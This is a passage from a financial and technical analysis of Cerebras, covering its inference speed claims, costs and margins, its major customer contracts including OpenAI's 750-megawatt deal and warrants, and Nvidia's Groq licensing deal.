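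GPU services have sped up elsewhere too. In June, Willison got 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds from a Google Gemma model that Nvidia was hosting, or about 550 per second including the initial wait. Cerebras also competes on speed with other kinds of chips. Willison reported in February that Taalas, a Canadian start-up, served Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens per second. Taalas builds the weights of a single model into the chip, which makes it extremely fast but almost impossible to use for anything else.

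None of Cerebras's speed multiples comes from MLPerf, the chip industry's shared benchmark, which Cerebras had not entered by the end of 2025. Entrants must describe their hardware and reach a set level of accuracy. Those requirements would have made the prospectus charts easier to assess, because the charts don't identify the GPUs or the numerical precision used.

### Did anyone check the answers?

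A provider can speed up a model by storing its weights less precisely, but this may make its answers worse. The prospectus charts show speeds but no accuracy scores. In its September 2025 post, Cerebras says that both it and Nvidia run leading models at "full bit precision", but the post includes no test of answer quality.

It does claim an "accuracy advantage" there, on the grounds that a machine 21 times faster can do 21 times as much reasoning in the same time. The extra reasoning may well lead to better answers on hard problems, but this doesn't show whether the same model, given the same number of tokens, answers as well on Cerebras as on a GPU.

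There is no particular reason to suspect that Cerebras's speed reduces the quality of a model's output. The speed comes mostly from the wafer's hardware, and speculative decoding doesn't change the quality if the provider implements it properly. GPU services that run four-bit versions of a model may be the ones losing accuracy, in which case the speed charts make them look better than they would in a comparison at equal accuracy.

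When he introduced the CS-4, Feldman admitted that fast inference had historically meant "using smaller and less capable models", as Cerebras quotes him. Codex-Spark was one of these smaller models. Users who switched to it for speed also got a weaker model, and a ratio of tokens per second doesn't measure that difference.

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that lower precision can distort its speed comparisons. It asks providers to disclose the precision they use, and its Endpoint Accuracy Index measures how much quality varies between providers of the same model. The index covers only some popular open models, and Cerebras doesn't cite a score from it alongside its speeds.

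## What does the speed cost to provide, and will users pay for it?

At ordinary speeds, GPUs can generate a large model's tokens for a small fraction of what they cost on wafers. Cerebras competes on price only when users want answers faster than GPUs can deliver them while processing reasonably large batches of requests. Its business therefore depends on how many users want that speed and how much extra they will pay for it.

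### Throughput against speed

A provider trades speed against cost when it chooses a batch size. With larger batches, a machine serves more people and produces more tokens in total, so each token costs less, but each person gets them more slowly. On the GPU setup that SemiAnalysis tested at many batch sizes, a token at the fast end of the range costs about 30 times as much as one at the slow end, for ten times the speed.

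Providers can move along the curve by changing the batch size, but better hardware or software shifts the whole curve. Xie and colleagues argue that chips that keep models in SRAM shift it by serving more users at premium speeds and by reaching speeds that GPUs can't.

Newer GPUs also provide more throughput at a given speed per user, and the gains have been largest at high speeds. In SemiAnalysis's tests, Nvidia's GB300 rack had 20 times the throughput of the older H100 at 40 tokens per second per user, and 100 times at 120. This weakens the MeshRT study's finding that wafers can slightly exceed the throughput of GPUs with the same power budget, because the study used H200s, which are much closer to the H100 than to the GB300.

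### Where each machine is cheaper

For a comparison at equal cost, Xie and colleagues set one wafer against about $1 million of GPUs, which buys 16. Sixteen B300s read 128 terabytes per second from their HBM, while the wafer reads 21,000 from its SRAM. But the GPUs can do 216 quadrillion operations per second at their peak, and the wafer only 15.6 quadrillion. The GPUs pull ahead once they do enough work with each byte:

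15.6 quadrillion operations ÷ 128 terabytes ≈ 120 operations per byte

With four-bit weights, each request in a batch adds four operations per byte, so the GPUs overtake the wafer at a batch of about 30 requests. The GPUs need a larger batch to do so with a mixture-of-experts model, because the requests are spread over different experts. The calculation also leaves out the time GPUs spend communicating, which would favour the wafer if included, and memory capacity, which would favour the GPUs.

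Capacity matters a great deal for large models with long contexts. The table shows equipment costs calculated from the throughput figures for Kimi K3 with 256,000-token requests and for SemiAnalysis's GPU setup. The calculation uses the same rough prices and assumes that the machines run at full load for four years.

| Setup | Tokens per second per user | Equipment cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
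| SemiAnalysis's GPU setup, large batches | 25 | $0.08 |
| SemiAnalysis's GPU setup, small batches | 260 | $2.50 |
| Kimi K3 on GB300 racks, memory full | about 32 | $0.26 |
| Kimi K3 on 59 wafers, memory full | 1,000 | $2.50 |

The K3 rows use theoretical upper limits, and no row includes electricity, buildings, staff or idle time, so a provider would have to charge considerably more. On these figures, K3 costs about nine times as much per token on wafers, and the tokens arrive about 30 times as fast. At its fastest, the GPU setup costs about as much per token as the wafers but is only a quarter as fast. This suggests that wafers become cheaper somewhere in the hundreds of tokens per second, but the comparison is rough because the two setups run different models.

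### A system's price and power

Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one CS-3 and its memory server cost about $450,000. An ordinary TSMC wafer costs around $20,000, less than 5% of that. The rest includes extra masks, custom cooling and Vicor's power converters, which cost almost as much as what TSMC supplies. Cerebras also assembles the systems itself instead of using a contract manufacturer.

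The estimate was $350,000 until memory prices rose at the end of 2025. Cerebras avoids the HBM shortage, as it tells investors, but the ordinary memory in each system's server also became more expensive.

If parts were the only cost and Cerebras earned its late-2025 hardware margin of 49%, a system would sell for about $880,000. That is consistent with the comparison to $1 million of GPUs.

A wafer draws about 25 kilowatts, so one megawatt can run at most 40, and fewer once pumps and chillers are included. Output per megawatt depends heavily on the model. In the MeshRT projections for GPT-OSS-120B, eight wafers at 25 kilowatts each would produce about 800,000 tokens per second per megawatt, and the H200s about 690,000. For K3 with 256,000-token requests, wafers could produce at most about 128,000 tokens per second per megawatt, while GB300 racks, at roughly 140 kilowatts each, could reach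 about a million.

OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is worth more than $20 billion for 750 megawatts, or at least $27 million per megawatt, over terms of three to four years. At 40 wafers per megawatt, that is about $670,000 per wafer, less than Cerebras could probably get by selling the system. The CS-4, which is twice as fast and draws about 43 kilowatts per wafer, would bring in about $1.15 million per wafer. These estimates are rough because the contract's megawatts may include power for cooling, but they suggest that Cerebras needs the CS-4 to make the deal pay well.

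### Gross margins

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct costs of what a company sells. In the last quarter of 2025, Cerebras took in $49.8 million from cloud and other services and spent $39.5 million providing them, a margin of about 21%. Its hardware margin was 49%. The table shows both margins into 2026, and its last column gives the company's adjusted "core" margin.

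| Quarter | Hardware | Cloud and other services | Total | Total, core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 31% | 68% | 42% | 42% |
| Q2 2025 | 34% | 26% | 31% | 31% |
| Q3 2025 | 50% | 16% | 41% | 41% |
| Q4 2025 | 49% | 21% | 41% | 41% |
| Q1 2026 | 41% | 49% | 45% | 47% |
| Q2 2026 | 2% | 20% | 14% | 41% |
| Q3 2026 | – | – | 20% | 35–40% (estimate) |

The 68% from early 2025 doesn't reliably show what fast answers cost to provide. "Other services" include support for machines that customers have already bought, and Cerebras was only beginning to build up its inference service at the time. As it did so, revenue from cloud and other services grew by $20 million between the first and last quarters of 2025, while costs grew by $30 million.

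The margin then rose to 49% in the first quarter of 2026, because most of a cloud service's costs, such as the building and the machines, stay the same however much customers use it. Revenue grew by $33 million that quarter and costs by less than $3 million, so Cerebras was probably filling capacity it had already paid for. In the second quarter it added capacity again, and costs rose by $59 million while revenue rose by $43 million.

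The core margin leaves out three things, which Cerebras (2026) defines in its first-quarter results. The second-quarter results from Cerebras (2026) show how much each one matters:

1. Warrants. Accounting rules treat the value of a customer's warrant as a discount and subtract it from revenue over the life of the contract. Adding this back raises the second-quarter margin from 14% to 31%.

2. Stock-based pay, with the related payroll tax, for employees whose work counts as a direct cost. Leaving it out adds another 7 points. The IPO made this item unusually large.

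3. Pass-through revenue. Some customers reimburse Cerebras for data-centre costs, on which it earns about 3%. Removing both the revenue and the costs adds the last 2 points or so and brings the margin to 41%.

The third adjustment is reasonable, since passing on a bill doesn't show the value of fast answers. The first is harder to defend. Cerebras argues that warrants involve no cash and don't reflect its prices, but a customer who receives valuable shares with a purchase may accept a higher cash price. In the second quarter, warrants made up $28 million of the $82 million in core hardware revenue, about a third. The unadjusted figure is a better measure of what customers pay.

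Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) gives a third-quarter gross margin of 20%, against an expected 35.7%. The 20% almost certainly follows standard accounting, but the expected figure may not, which could make the shortfall look worse than it was. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) puts the warrant reduction at $36.4 million on revenue of $210.8 million. Adding back that reduction and a plausible amount of stock pay gives a core margin of roughly 35% to 40%, compared with Cerebras's forecast of 38% to 40%.

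In August, Cerebras forecast a core margin of 41% to 43% for 2026. It expected the margin to start recovering in the fourth quarter as more of its own data-centre capacity opened. Its long-term target is more than 60%, according to Webull.

### Why buildings limit cloud sales

Customers who buy Cerebras's machines find their own space for them, but to sell cloud service, Cerebras has to find buildings with enough power and cooling. It competes for that space with companies that want it for GPUs. Cerebras expected to increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold in 2026, but a data centre usually takes much longer to build than the machines inside it.

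Because of the shortage, Cerebras leased back some of its own systems from cloud customers to meet demand, which took about 5 points off its second-quarter margin, according to Webull. It had warned investors in June that it would rent capacity from others while it built its own (MarketBeat, 2026). The shares fell 10% after that announcement, even though revenue had nearly doubled (Dina, 2026, *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*).

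By August, Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027, and by November it had 700. OpenAI alone has committed to buy 750 megawatts by the end of 2028, so Cerebras needs more capacity before it can serve many other large cloud customers.

Cerebras also needs money well before the revenue arrives. Its operating-lease obligations, mostly for data centres and offices, more than doubled in the first half of 2026, from $262 million to $569 million. It also spent $549 million on property and equipment in those six months. Before the IPO, it arranged up to $250 million in credit that it could initially use only for bank guarantees to data-centre landlords and developers.

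The CS-3 needs a higher flow of cooling water than Nvidia's racks, which makes suitable data centres harder to find because many new ones have equipment sized for Nvidia. Xie and colleagues say operators have to install larger pumps and pipes for the CS-3. The researchers expect the CS-4's flow rate to be close to Nvidia's, which would let Cerebras use more standard equipment.

The trade-off between speed and throughput matters more when power is scarce, too. A company with limited power produces fewer tokens in total when it sells fast ones, so it has to charge enough for them to make up for the lost volume. Cerebras says that letting AMD's chips handle part of the work will raise throughput by up to five times. If it achieves that in normal use, it would help more than almost any saving on parts.

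### Paying for a faster model

AI companies already sell the same model at several speeds. OpenAI and Anthropic each offer some combination of fast, priority, standard and batch service, charging more for quicker answers and less if customers can wait.

SemiAnalysis gives the most detailed account of a buyer's behaviour, based on its own spending. Anthropic charged six times the standard price for a fast mode of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, which was supposed to be 2.5 times as fast. According to Xie and colleagues, this mode took 80% of SemiAnalysis's AI spending in April 2026, when the firm's total peaked at a rate of $10 million a year. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 without a fast mode, many of the firm's engineers refused to switch because they preferred the speed to a better model.

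Fast tokens cost six times as much, so the engineers used them less often than the 80% share of spending suggests. If the rest of the money went to standard Opus, about 40% of the tokens were fast, and the share was lower if it went to cheaper models. SemiAnalysis is also a single, unusually enthusiastic customer that studies AI hardware for a living. But it had favoured throughput over speed until late 2025, and it changed its mind while spending its own money.

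The same episode supports Cerebras's case less than it seems to. The fast mode ran at a little over 100 tokens per second, and later at about 70, compared with about 40 for the standard mode. GPUs can reach those speeds. The engineers showed that they would pay for two and a half times the speed, but we can't infer from this what they would pay for 25 times.

A simple calculation suggests that each further increase in speed is worth less. Suppose the standard price is $25 per million output tokens and the fast price is $150. At 40 tokens per second, a million tokens take about 6.9 hours; at 100, they take 2.8. The user pays $125 more and saves 4.2 hours, or about $30 per hour saved, which is a good deal for a company whose programmers would otherwise be waiting. When the fast mode slowed to 70 tokens per second, the price rose to about $42 per hour saved.

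Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens per second saves another 2.5 hours, worth $75 at $30 per hour. A user who was just willing to pay $150 for the fast mode should therefore pay at most $225 for a mode ten times faster. Someone whose time costs $100 per hour would pay much more, and someone who lets the model work overnight would pay nothing extra.

Model quality also limits the price. In May, Xie and colleagues doubted that the output of GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, the small coding model that OpenAI runs on Cerebras, was worth $10 billion. But they expected small models to match GPT-5.5 within a year, and thought people might then pay for great speed even if better models existed. By August, OpenAI's frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol ran on Cerebras at 750 tokens per second, so users no longer had to choose a weaker model to get most of the speed.

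### When the model isn't what takes the time

Coding agents, which write code, run it and react to the results, are the main use that Cerebras points to. They produce many tokens, but they also spend time running tools such as test programs and web searches, which a faster chip doesn't speed up.

Take a task of 100 seconds in which the model writes for 50 and tools run for the other 50. If the model writes 15 times faster, its part shrinks to 3.3 seconds, but the tools still need 50. The task takes 53.3 seconds, so it finishes 1.9 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast model could only double the speed. The general rule is

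speedup of the task = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

where p is the share of the time that the model spends writing and s is how much faster it becomes. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after the same Gene Amdahl whose company failed to build a wafer-scale chip.

| Share of time spent writing | Model 2.5 times faster | 5 times faster | 15 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
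| 50% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

In the 50% case, a mode that is 2.5 times faster saves 30 seconds, and one that is 15 times faster saves only 17 more. A GPU service with a good fast mode therefore provides most of the benefit. The agent also has to read what each tool returns before it can continue, and the wafer has no clear advantage in this step, called prefill.

People do use faster models differently. A developer might replace a slow test with a quick one once the test becomes the bottleneck, or ask the model for several solutions in the time one used to take. Tasks with long reasoning and few tool calls are also much closer to the top row of the table.

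### A niche or the whole market?

Sceptics see fast inference as a niche. They expect a minority of users to pay a premium for live coding, voice or similar work, while most tokens will come from jobs where nobody is waiting and buyers choose the cheapest provider. The growth of agents that work unattended for hours supports this view, as does Activant Capital's argument that buyers increasingly want capacity.

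Andrew Feldman compares AI to search, where he says nobody wants a slow product. People didn't ask for faster search engines in advance, but they stopped tolerating delays once they had them, and he expects the same with AI. Some evidence for this comes from new uses that a slow model couldn't serve at all. The security company CrowdStrike, for example, uses language models running on Cerebras to inspect network traffic as it passes through.

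The analogy leaves out the price, though. Search users don't pay for each query, so they never have to decide whether a faster result is worth nine times as much. AI customers do have to decide, and many choose a slower service when it costs less. Nearly every search also has a person waiting for the result, unlike an agent running overnight.

We can't yet tell from Cerebras's sales whether users will pay for speed, because computing power of every kind is scarce. In November, Feldman told analysts that long waits and high prices for GPUs were creating an opportunity for Cerebras, particularly in hardware (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*). Customers who buy a wafer because they can't get GPUs may go back to GPUs when the shortage ends.

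## Who are the customers, and what have they committed to?

Two related organisations in Abu Dhabi supplied 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025. OpenAI, the best-known name in the IPO pitch, contributed no revenue under its new agreement that year, but has since become Cerebras's most important customer. It agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity, lent Cerebras $1 billion and received a warrant for up to 33.4 million shares. Cerebras has said much less about the size of its deals with Amazon and Microsoft.

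### The names and the revenue

Cerebras uses the word "customers" in two senses in its prospectus. In the sales pitch, it means the organisations that end up using Cerebras's computing. In the audited accounts, it means only the parties that Cerebras invoices. The famous names mostly belong to the pitch. The accounts look like this:

| Customer | Share of 2025 revenue | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) | 62% | $316 million |
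| G42 | 24% | $122 million |
| Everyone else | 14% | $71 million |

MBZUAI is an AI university in Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI and G42 are related parties under accounting rules, so adding the university as a customer did little to spread Cerebras's risk. At the end of 2025, MBZUAI accounted for 78% of the money customers owed Cerebras.

Hardware brought in $358 million in 2025. All other customers together spent only $71 million on hardware and services combined, so the two Abu Dhabi customers accounted for at least about four fifths of the hardware revenue. Revenue from the other customers grew from at most $44 million in 2024.

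Cerebras assigns revenue to regions by billing address, which hides some of this. It assigned 97% of its 2024 revenue to the United States, although G42 supplied 85% of the total that year. In 2025, revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from $8 million to $322 million, close to what MBZUAI paid. If Cerebras still billed G42 in the United States, only about $65 million of that year's $188 million in US revenue came from other customers.

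Two other passages in the prospectus can mislead a quick reader. One lists Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot as coding tools that need speed. The list is an argument about demand, and inclusion doesn't mean a tool's maker buys from Cerebras. The other passage reports that the ten largest customers raised their combined spending by about 80% within a year of their first purchase. Two related buyers provide 86% of revenue, so the combined figure mostly reflects their spending.

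### G42 and the security review

The US government became involved because G42 wanted to be a shareholder in Cerebras as well as a customer, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign investments but not ordinary sales. Hornstein, Roof and Weinberg, in *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*, write that the government scrutinised the relationship after Cerebras filed to go public in 2024, and that Cerebras withdrew its prospectus the following year. The committee had cleared the partnership by then, so the review is a better explanation for the delay than for the withdrawal.

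The planned investment also led to the accounting gain that gave Cerebras a profit for 2025. Cerebras had promised to sell preferred shares later at a fixed price. As the company became more valuable, that promise became a liability, and Cerebras recorded a $401 million paper loss on it in 2024. The investors' commitment expired in April 2025 with the shares unsold, which removed the liability and produced a $363 million gain. Burke links this item to G42, Cerebras's backer.

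G42 still got shares, through two warrants that Cerebras issued in December 2025 and April 2026. The warrants covered 3.5 million shares in total at one cent each, and G42 exercised both within about a month. At the IPO price, those shares were worth $650 million, considerably more than G42 and MBZUAI together paid Cerebras in 2025. They are Class N shares, which carry no votes. That probably makes a foreign stake less contentious, although holders can convert them into ordinary shares.

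The US government keeps some influence over this business even without another investment review, because Cerebras needs an export licence, or an exception to the rules, to ship its systems abroad.

### What it means to buy 750 megawatts

Cerebras and OpenAI signed their agreement in December 2025 and announced it in January 2026. They probably signed it on 24 December, since the warrant that came with it expires on 24 December 2035.

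OpenAI committed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity, which Cerebras expects to install in stages from 2026 through 2028. The "three-year deal" in press summaries refers to this delivery period. Each stage then runs for three or four years, and OpenAI can extend it to five, so the last payments could come in 2033. OpenAI also has an option on another 1,250 megawatts by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts.

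A megawatt measures electrical power, so a contract in megawatts sets how much electricity the machines may use, not how much they can compute. AI companies use the unit because power often limits a data centre and because the chips will change before the contract ends. The power in OpenAI's order would run at most 30,000 CS-3 systems or about 17,000 of the faster wafers in the CS-4, and fewer if the contract counts the power for cooling.

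This way of buying also divides the risk. Under the take-or-pay contract, OpenAI must pay for each stage once Cerebras delivers it, whether or not OpenAI uses it. If users don't want fast answers at a high price, OpenAI bears the loss for the first few years. Cerebras bears the risk of failing to build the capacity on time, or to find another user when OpenAI's terms end. Cerebras's own leases can run much longer than those terms. In March 2026 it signed a ten-year lease on a data centre in Canada, with minimum payments of about $2.2 billion.

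### Why some reports said $10 billion

In January, eWeek and others put the OpenAI deal at $10 billion, less than half of Cerebras's own figure. The larger figure doesn't seem to reflect a later, bigger order, because according to the prospectus, OpenAI committed to the full 750 megawatts the previous December.

The smaller figure is also hard to reconcile with the cost of the hardware. $10 billion for 30,000 CS-3 systems is about $333,000 each, well below Xie and colleagues' estimate for the parts alone. Cerebras would lose money at that price, so $10 billion was most likely a cautious minimum that reporters repeated as the total. Part of the gap may come from OpenAI's reimbursements for data-centre costs, which Cerebras counts as revenue.

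At the end of 2025, Cerebras had $24.6 billion of revenue under contract, most of it from OpenAI. It expected to record only about 15% of the total by the end of 2027.

### Delivery duties, termination and exclusivity

OpenAI's promise to pay depends on Cerebras delivering each stage by a set date, across a specified number of data centres, with a minimum capacity at each campus. The sites also have to meet physical security and cybersecurity requirements. These conditions rule out some buildings that Cerebras might otherwise rent quickly.

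OpenAI can cancel part or all of the agreement if Cerebras misses the dates or if the service fails too often. A landlord's delay doesn't necessarily excuse Cerebras, and the penalties the landlord owes may not cover Cerebras's losses. Cerebras says it has already had disputes with data-centre providers. The 750 megawatts are therefore a firm order only as long as Cerebras can find and equip the buildings. This is the part of its business with the shortest record, since it only began selling inference through its own cloud in August 2024.

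The agreement also bars Cerebras from selling certain products and services to certain named competitors of OpenAI, or from working with them. Cerebras warns investors that this could shut it out of business with leading AI companies, but the warning doesn't name them. Anthropic and Google would be obvious candidates. Cerebras cites sales of Anthropic's Claude Code as evidence of demand, but that evidence looks weaker if Anthropic is on the list, because Cerebras couldn't sell to it.

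Cerebras already depends on a few buyers, so exclusivity is a major concession. Cerebras can still replace G42 with OpenAI as its main customer, but exclusivity makes it harder to find a third customer of the same size.

### The loan

In January 2026, OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1.0 billion to speed up engineering, manufacturing and data-centre construction. The loan carries 6% interest, or roughly $60 million a year at first. Cerebras has to repay it in equal instalments over three years, starting after it delivers the last of the first 250 megawatts and finishing by the end of 2032.

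Cerebras can repay its loan from OpenAI in computing capacity or hardware instead of cash, and OpenAI then waives the interest. In that case, the loan works like an advance payment that Cerebras uses to build machines for OpenAI's use.

The loan also gives OpenAI leverage over Cerebras. If the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the whole balance at once. OpenAI can also tell the bank to stop following Cerebras's instructions about the borrowed money. At the end of 2025, Cerebras had $702 million in cash, less than the loan, so an early end to the agreement could have threatened the company before the IPO. The IPO raised more than $5 billion after costs, so losing the revenue from the agreement would now be a far greater danger than having to repay the loan.

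### The warrants

OpenAI's warrant costs it almost nothing to exercise, and the shares become available in three parts.

1. The first 4.5 million shares vested in January, when OpenAI made the loan.

2. Another 5.6 million vest when Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, based on the average share price over 30 days, or when OpenAI has paid certain fees. With the share count after the IPO, $40 billion is about $179 per share, slightly below the offer price.

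3. The remaining 23.4 million vest in steps on the delivery dates for capacity. OpenAI gets all of them only if it buys the full 2 gigawatts.

The first part, 4.5 million shares, gave OpenAI a very large return on its loan. The shares were worth about $400 million at the $89 per share that private investors paid in the same month. At the close of the first day of trading, they were worth $1.39 billion, more than OpenAI had lent, and Cerebras still had to repay the loan. *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI* (Hornstein, Roof and Weinberg) reasonably counts OpenAI among the winners.

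Three customers had received or been promised warrants by the time of the IPO. The last column shows what each would gain at $185 per share if all the shares vested.

| Holder | Shares | Price per share | Main conditions | Gain at $185 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33.4 million | $0.00001 | The loan, market value or fees, and capacity up to 2 gigawatts | $6.2 billion |
| G42, December 2025 | 1.9 million | $0.01 | None outstanding | $344 million |
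| G42, April 2026 | 1.7 million | $0.01 | None outstanding | $306 million |
| Amazon Web Services | 2.7 million | $100 | Purchases well beyond a first lease, and other triggers | $229 million |

The OpenAI warrant can be read as a discount. If the third part vests in proportion to capacity, OpenAI would receive about 18.8 million shares for the 750 megawatts it has to buy. At $185 a share, they would be worth $3.5 billion, about a sixth of a $20 billion contract. Neither side could have known the shares would be worth that much when they signed. In December 2025, Cerebras bought back shares from employees at $36.23, and at that price the entire warrant was worth $1.2 billion.

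### Do Cerebras and OpenAI finance each other?

Critics often say that suppliers and customers in AI deals fund each other, so orders that look like independent demand are partly the same money circulating between them. In the usual example, a chip maker invests in an AI company, which then spends the money on its chips. If one gets into trouble, the other loses both an investment and a customer or supplier.

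The OpenAI agreement has some of these features. OpenAI supplies the cash that Cerebras needs to fulfil OpenAI's order. It also owns part of Cerebras, so it benefits when its order makes Cerebras look more valuable. Cerebras's share price rose from $36 to $89 between the December buyback and the January funding round, around the time the two companies announced the deal. The order surely contributed to that rise, though it can't be the only reason.

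The landlord of Cerebras's Canadian data centre also invested in the company, buying $15 million of its shares at the same time as it signed the $2.2 billion lease.

Cerebras says in its prospectus that it believes its dealings with OpenAI and other related parties were on terms comparable to those between unconnected companies. It also says that customers with warrants still pay the full invoiced amount in cash.

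The direction of the payments is a better defence than either of these, because OpenAI both lends Cerebras money and pays it fees. Cerebras doesn't lend OpenAI the money to buy its machines, so it hasn't manufactured demand in the way critics fear from chip makers that invest in their customers. But it has given away shares, which dilutes other shareholders. OpenAI's warrant covers about 11% of the fully diluted share count.

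The criticism casts more doubt on the price than on the demand. The contract shows that OpenAI wants fast inference, but OpenAI might not have paid more than $20 billion for it without the shares. Cerebras itself lists equity investments in customers among the tactics that larger competitors might use against it.

### What OpenAI runs on the wafers

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, its small coding model, on 12 February 2026, seven weeks after the probable date of the agreement. At launch it generated about 1,000 tokens per second, so programmers could see edits almost at once and correct them, but they still needed the larger model for harder work.

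Burke sees Codex-Spark as the best argument for the whole contract, because coding agents use so many tokens that they might fill all the capacity OpenAI has ordered. Spark alone would probably struggle to do so. If it shares GPT-OSS-120B's architecture, the MeshRT projections imply that 750 megawatts of CS-3 systems could produce about 600 million tokens per second, or about 50 trillion a day, from this one small model.

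Larger models would fill the capacity much faster. For long requests to Kimi K3, memory would limit the same 750 megawatts to about 96 million tokens per second. OpenAI's later decision to run its frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras is therefore better evidence than Spark was that it could fill the contracted capacity.

Cerebras's quarterly results allow only an estimate of OpenAI's share of 2026 revenue. In the third quarter, cloud and other services brought in $141.9 million of the $210.8 million total, according to 24/7 Wall St. If OpenAI takes its capacity as a cloud service, its share was at most about two thirds. A year earlier, before the agreement, cloud and other services brought in about $39 million. If OpenAI accounted for all the growth, it supplied about half of the quarter's revenue. Its share may be lower, because Cerebras also sells cloud capacity to G42 and MBZUAI.

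The results also suggest that OpenAI was already paying for working data centres. EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026) gives core revenue of $230.9 million for the quarter. Total revenue is about $16 million higher than this once the $36.4 million warrant reduction is added back, and the difference should be reimbursed data-centre costs. Cerebras's prospectus connects such reimbursements with the OpenAI agreement.

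Hardware revenue fell over the same year from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. Abu Dhabi bought most of the hardware in 2025, so Cerebras probably depends less on Abu Dhabi than before. But it has mainly exchanged one large customer for another, OpenAI, which at least has a binding multiyear contract. The earlier hardware sales came with no comparable commitment to future orders.

### Amazon's term sheet

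Amazon's cloud business, AWS, signed a term sheet with Cerebras in March 2026. It plans to install Cerebras systems alongside Amazon's Trainium3 chips in its data centres and sell access to them through Bedrock, its service for using AI models.

Cerebras's term sheet with AWS is partly binding. AWS has committed to a first lease lasting several years, although that deployment depends on the system meeting technical milestones. Cerebras has committed to prices, exclusivity and a minimum amount of capacity that it must make available to AWS. It therefore has to be ready for large orders that AWS hasn't yet promised to place. When Cerebras went public two months later, the companies still had to negotiate the final contracts, and Cerebras warned that they might fail to agree.

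The warrant likewise depends mainly on AWS buying far more than the first lease covers. It lets AWS buy 2.7 million shares at $100 each over seven years. That price was above the $89 that private investors had just paid, so AWS would gain only if Cerebras became more valuable. OpenAI, by contrast, would have gained at almost any share price. The difference probably reflects how much more OpenAI agreed to buy, and how much Cerebras needed its first very large customer outside Abu Dhabi.

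The deal's greatest value to Cerebras may be distribution, because companies that already use AWS could try fast inference without signing a contract with a new supplier. AWS would also run the systems in its own buildings, relieving Cerebras of its hardest problem. The relationship has tensions, because Cerebras names Amazon as a competitor but relies on AWS for some of its data transmission.

### Meta's small role

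Meta is much less prominent in Cerebras's accounts than in its publicity. In 2025 the two companies announced a partnership on the Llama API, a service for using Meta's Llama models, that let developers choose to have Cerebras run the model. Meta was offering Cerebras's speed to outside developers, not ordering machines for its own products.

Cerebras's accounts show that only MBZUAI and G42 supplied 10% or more of its revenue in 2025. Meta therefore paid less than $51 million, and probably much less, since it and all the other customers together supplied only $71 million. In its prospectus, Cerebras mentions Meta as one of several companies with voice applications and digital characters. Cerebras also warns there about the loss of significant customers, and names OpenAI, G42, MBZUAI and AWS but not Meta.

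### Microsoft, Oracle and the marketplaces

Cerebras signed an agreement with Microsoft in October 2026 and announced it with its third-quarter results on 12 November. Its shares rose 17%, which Wheatley attributes to both the deal and revenue growth. Chief executive Andrew Feldman told CNBC that revenue from the agreement could begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes.

The size of Microsoft's commitment isn't public. According to ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026), a Russian report based on the trade publication DataCenter Dynamics, Feldman promised details in 2027. Investors reacted to Microsoft's involvement without knowing how many megawatts the contract covers, how long it lasts or whether it includes a warrant. The deal does imply that either Microsoft isn't among the competitors Cerebras has to avoid under OpenAI's exclusivity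 clause, or the clause leaves room for the products Microsoft wants.

ServerNews calls Microsoft the third cloud giant to choose Cerebras, after AWS and Oracle. It reports an agreement with Oracle but gives no terms, so Oracle can't yet be counted as a large customer.

Microsoft had appeared in Cerebras's material before, as a sales channel. At the time of the IPO, developers could already reach Cerebras through Microsoft Marketplace, AWS Marketplace, IBM's watsonx, Vercel, OpenRouter and Hugging Face. A listing lets customers find the service and pay for the tokens they use, but it commits neither them nor the marketplace's owner to buy anything. Cerebras has both a lease with Amazon and a listing on its marketplace, but only the lease comes with committed revenue.

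Smaller users reach Cerebras through such channels or buy from it directly. The prospectus names AlphaSense, which searches business documents for analysts, and Tavus and OpenCall, which make conversational software. These customers usually pay by the token or reserve capacity for a short period. Cerebras says many start by paying for what they use and later reserve capacity, which would make them valuable as a group. It also warns that many are start-ups that need a lot of capital and may fail, while its own data-centre leases are hard to end early.

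## How has Nvidia responded, and why do the two companies now work together?

In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion for technology and staff from Groq, a start-up whose chips, like Cerebras's, keep models in SRAM. A year later it announced a joint system with Cerebras, in which Nvidia's GPUs process the prompt and Cerebras's wafers generate the answer. Cerebras wants this because processing long prompts takes up most of its wafers' time. Nvidia can sell GPUs to customers who might otherwise pair Cerebras's wafers with chips from AMD or Amazon.

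### The Groq deal

Groq announced on 24 December 2025 that Nvidia would license its technology and hire several of its leaders, including its founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross. Alex Davis, whose firm had invested in Groq, told CNBC that the price was $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025). Investors had previously valued Groq at close to $7 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025).

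Groq still exists and runs its own cloud service, and the licence is nonexclusive, though Cerebras and others have since called the deal an acquisition. SiliconANGLE calls such deals reverse acquihires. The buyer gets a start-up's technology and people without buying the company, and so avoids much of the antitrust scrutiny an acquisition can attract.

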